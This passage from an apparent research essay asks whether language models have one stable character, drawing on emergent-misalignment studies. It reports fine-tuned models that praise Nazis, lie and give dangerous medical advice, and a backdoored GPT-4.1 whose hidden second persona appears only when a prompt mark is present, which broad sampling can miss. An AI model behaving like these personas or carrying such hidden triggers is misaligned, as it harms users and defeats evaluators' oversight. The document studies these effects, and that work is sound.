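Most of the characters in these experiments appeared because a researcher asked for them. A defender of the single-character claim can object that a network may represent Damien Kross in detail but behave like him only when asked. Crime novelists represent murderers well enough to predict what they will do, and nobody concludes that the novelists are several people. On this view, the map of 275 roles shows what the Assistant can imagine or perform.

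Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word "persona" for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that researchers can recognise in different contexts, and they accept that many of the characters a model can play may not qualify. Their clearest examples are the helpful assistant and a malicious character that appears without a role prompt after certain kinds of further training. By this standard, counting the roles a model can play would greatly overstate how many personas it has.

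The objection is right that being able to represent a character does not show any tendency to adopt it. Novelists keep their own preferences while writing a murderer's lines, but comparing a model to a novelist assumes that there is also a person with their own values behind the model's performance, which is what the claim needs to establish. When Gemma played Kross, the direction that had tracked the Assistant's preferences tracked Kross's instead, and a search for the Assistant's preferences underneath found nothing special.

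The defender could instead make the narrower claim that the network has one character whenever nobody asks for another. The drift conversations are relevant here because they contained no role instructions. They show a model leaving the Assistant's usual range, which is different from adopting a second character with its own values. But Llama's response to the distressed user still counts against the narrower claim, because an emotional conversation was enough to change how it treated someone at risk.

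## Fine-tuning that changes or adds a character

An emotional conversation moved Llama away from the Assistant only while the conversation lasted. Further training has a lasting effect, so it is a harder test of how stable a network's values are. If the network were one character with stable values, training it to write bad code should change its coding but mostly not its views about people and power. If training replaced those views, the new ones should appear in every context.

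### Flawed code and unrelated answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from an AI system. *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026.

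Two control experiments helped identify the cause. Training on secure code for the same requests did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what sort of character would write each answer. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious or incompetent, while someone who supplies them on request is only following instructions. The same reasoning covers harmless cases. A model trained to use archaic bird names also said the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century speaker might.

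The change was far from complete. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on 8 selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. If a model gives misaligned answers to a question one time in five, the entropy over the two categories, aligned and misaligned, is 0.72 bits. If fine-tuning had replaced one settled character with another, this entropy would be close to zero both before and after.

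The spread of changes from code to politics is good evidence that the network groups traits as people do. A defender of the single-character claim could argue that it also supports that claim, because a change in one value would affect the others only if they belonged together. But the persona selection model predicts the same spread, since traits come grouped in every character the network learned from text. The single-character claim less easily explains why several thousand programming examples were enough to shift the values at all.

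### The "toxic persona" feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of learned refusals cannot be the whole explanation.

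To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. Then they steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" reports that the feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was one it calls "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. In pretraining text, the feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the behavioural tests detected any change.

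In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened these features and weakened others associated with being an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits, taken from a network early in pretraining, could still steer it after post-training. The representations behind the new character, like the Assistant Axis, seem to have existed before anyone trained the network to use them.

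Nadaf tested whether the change depends on such material by identifying a small set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model that distinguish reckless speakers from careful ones, then blocking them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size made no difference. However, the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may have prevented learning altogether. Nadaf's model also failed to reproduce the original contrast between unrequested and requested flawed code, as training on requested flawed code produced at least as many misaligned answers.

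### Is the new character coherent?

The behaviour attributed to a "toxic persona" is less uniform than we would expect if a single villain had replaced the Assistant. Wang and colleagues found that different training data led to different kinds of misconduct, and that no single feature reproduced any model's full pattern. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also shows that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways.

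Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, compared how emergently misaligned models behave with how they describe themselves. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on flawed code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they too gave harmful answers to most of the test questions when sampled ten times. The version trained on flawed code recognised its harmless answers as its own 97% of the time, but its most harmful ones 14% of the time.

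This split makes "the model became evil" a poor description of the second group, but it does not prove that those versions lacked a character, since a hypocrite also has one. Harmful answers in all six versions varied from run to run.

Fine-tuning may also damage the network's ability to keep characters apart. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had four models play 100 people and answer 30 moral questions ten times as each person. After training on flawed code, the models chose the ends of the answer scale more often. In GPT-4o, the share of such answers rose from 19% to 73% after training on flawed code and to 48% after training on secure code. Repeated answers by the same simulated person also became less consistent. Their standard deviation grew on average roughly fourfold after flawed code and two and a half times after secure code, which suggests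 that fine-tuning on either kind of code caused much of the instability.

These results do not fit well with the idea that fine-tuning simply selects a villain character. The original models scored lower on caring and fairness when Costa and Vicente told them to play toxic characters, but the models trained on flawed code kept high scores on both. Fine-tuning could both select a character and damage the network, and neither effect would leave the network with one stable set of values.

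### A second character in a marked context

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, another paper by Betley and colleagues, includes an experiment that tests the single-character claim more directly. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, further training gave GPT-4.1 a second character, produced by the same weights as the first, that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular mark. The model identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved normally without the mark, but when the mark was present it could answer as a historical dictator and became broadly misaligned.

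This is a direct counterexample to inferring a single character from narrow output. It is close to two cases that were previously only hypothetical: the model with a fixed answer and a different character for each of two prompts, and the switch between Alice and Bob. The mark was not a request to play anyone, so the objection that other characters appear only when a user asks for them does not apply.

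In the marked context, the original model gave the dictator's name in only 31% of answers, so it was not especially narrow there. Dubiński and colleagues trained a variant that comes closer to the pure case. It gave the dictator's name nearly every time with its matching cue, and without the cue, seven of ten training runs produced the name in at most 1% of answers. Its stated identity was therefore almost fixed in each context. Its values changed less, with misaligned answers to general questions rising only from 6% to 13%. The cue itself also mentioned role-play.

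Second characters can also arise by accident. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% flawed code and 80% good conversations, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt's format resembled the flawed-code examples. Similarly, GPT-4.1 trained on the control data, which contained flawed code written on request, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the framing resembled that data. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, also found that a trained character could stay dormant until the context triggered it.

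Broad sampling may easily miss such a character. If one prompt in a thousand carries the mark, the entropy over characters across all prompts is only about 0.01 bits, and a test of 500 random prompts has a 61% chance of containing no marked prompt.

### Entropy before and after

Measuring entropy before and after such a change could show whether narrowing depends on which character is speaking. None of the follow-up studies above reports the entropy of a model's own answers at both points. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) has the nearest measurement. It compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, its chat version and a version of the chat model trained on flawed code. Giordani ran each model on the same answers from nine datasets and averaged the token entropy. The table gives four of the results.

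| Answers read | Base model | Chat model | After flawed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2.19 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 1.98 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| Flawed code | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Harmful instructions | 1.48 | 1.14 | 1.25 |

On all nine datasets, the misaligned model's output entropy was between the base model's and the chat model's, and closer to the chat model's. Giordani takes this and other evidence to mean that fine-tuning erodes what post-training taught, allowing the base model's behaviour to return. But most of the drop in entropy remained after fine-tuning made many answers harmful, so low entropy did not depend on keeping the Assistant's values.

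These figures were measured on text written by other people, and chat models can be far more confident when predicting their own text. Giordani also did not include a version trained on secure code, so any fine-tuning might have raised entropy by the same amount.

The missing experiment would compare one chat model before further training, after fine-tuning on flawed code, and after fine-tuning on secure code. Researchers would sample perhaps a hundred answers from each version to each of many open questions at temperature 1 and calculate the entropy of the answers. They would then repeat the questions in new wordings and contexts. If the narrow range of answers comes from a settled character, entropy should rise while the old and new characters both shape the answers, then fall once the new one dominates. If it comes from habits that fine-tuning leaves in place, entropy should stay low while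 the content of the answers changes.

### People change too

Replacing a character does not show that there was none before. People lose their faith, join violent movements or become cruel after a head injury, but this does not mean that they previously had no values. Similarly, emergent misalignment cannot show that GPT-4o had no stable character before it was fine-tuned on flawed code, only that any such character could change.

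The reply is weaker when fine-tuning adds a second character. A convert has given up the old beliefs, but the marked GPT-4.1 model kept both characters and switched between them depending on a detail of the prompt. A spy leading a double life is a closer comparison, but a spy's two roles serve one set of aims, and the experiments provide no evidence that the model's two characters do.

This kind of change can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on 6,000 examples of flawed code and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Retraining it instead on a similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The broad change in values was easier to undo than the coding habit, which is the opposite of what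 the single-character claim predicts. A defender of the claim could answer that the old Assistant had survived and quickly returned, but then the network would have contained two characters for a time.

### How firmly trained characters resist

Ordinary training does not erase a model's character. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained a small Llama chat model on school mathematics and tested it for antisocial traits. With small and medium amounts of training, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and methods that kept the model close to its starting distribution caused almost none. What the training examples imply about the speaker therefore seems to matter more than further training itself.

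When the character is introduced in training may also matter. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining was much more robust. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this idea to values. They trained 3-billion-parameter models from scratch and added short first-person reflections by an assistant character who follows a set of principles to about 10% of the documents. Some models saw the reflections throughout pretraining, some only near the end, and others never. All the models then had the same post-training.

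Models trained on the reflections from the start chose differently in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. The researchers then trained every model on 60,000 chemistry examples. Scores for values fell in all of them, but the models trained on the character from the start still scored higher than the others. Refusals were much more fragile. On one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and training on the character from the start gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data largely restored both values and refusals.

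This is the best evidence here that training can make values more durable than a surface habit such as refusing. But training on chemistry doesn't push a model toward other values, so the experiment tests whether the model forgets its values, not whether a rival character can replace them. The models were also small, and the researchers inferred values from the probabilities of fixed options because free answers were often evasive. Even in the models with the most durable values, pretraining had taught the assistant as one of many personas, and the values carried over to new dilemmas only when post-training matched the assistant persona.
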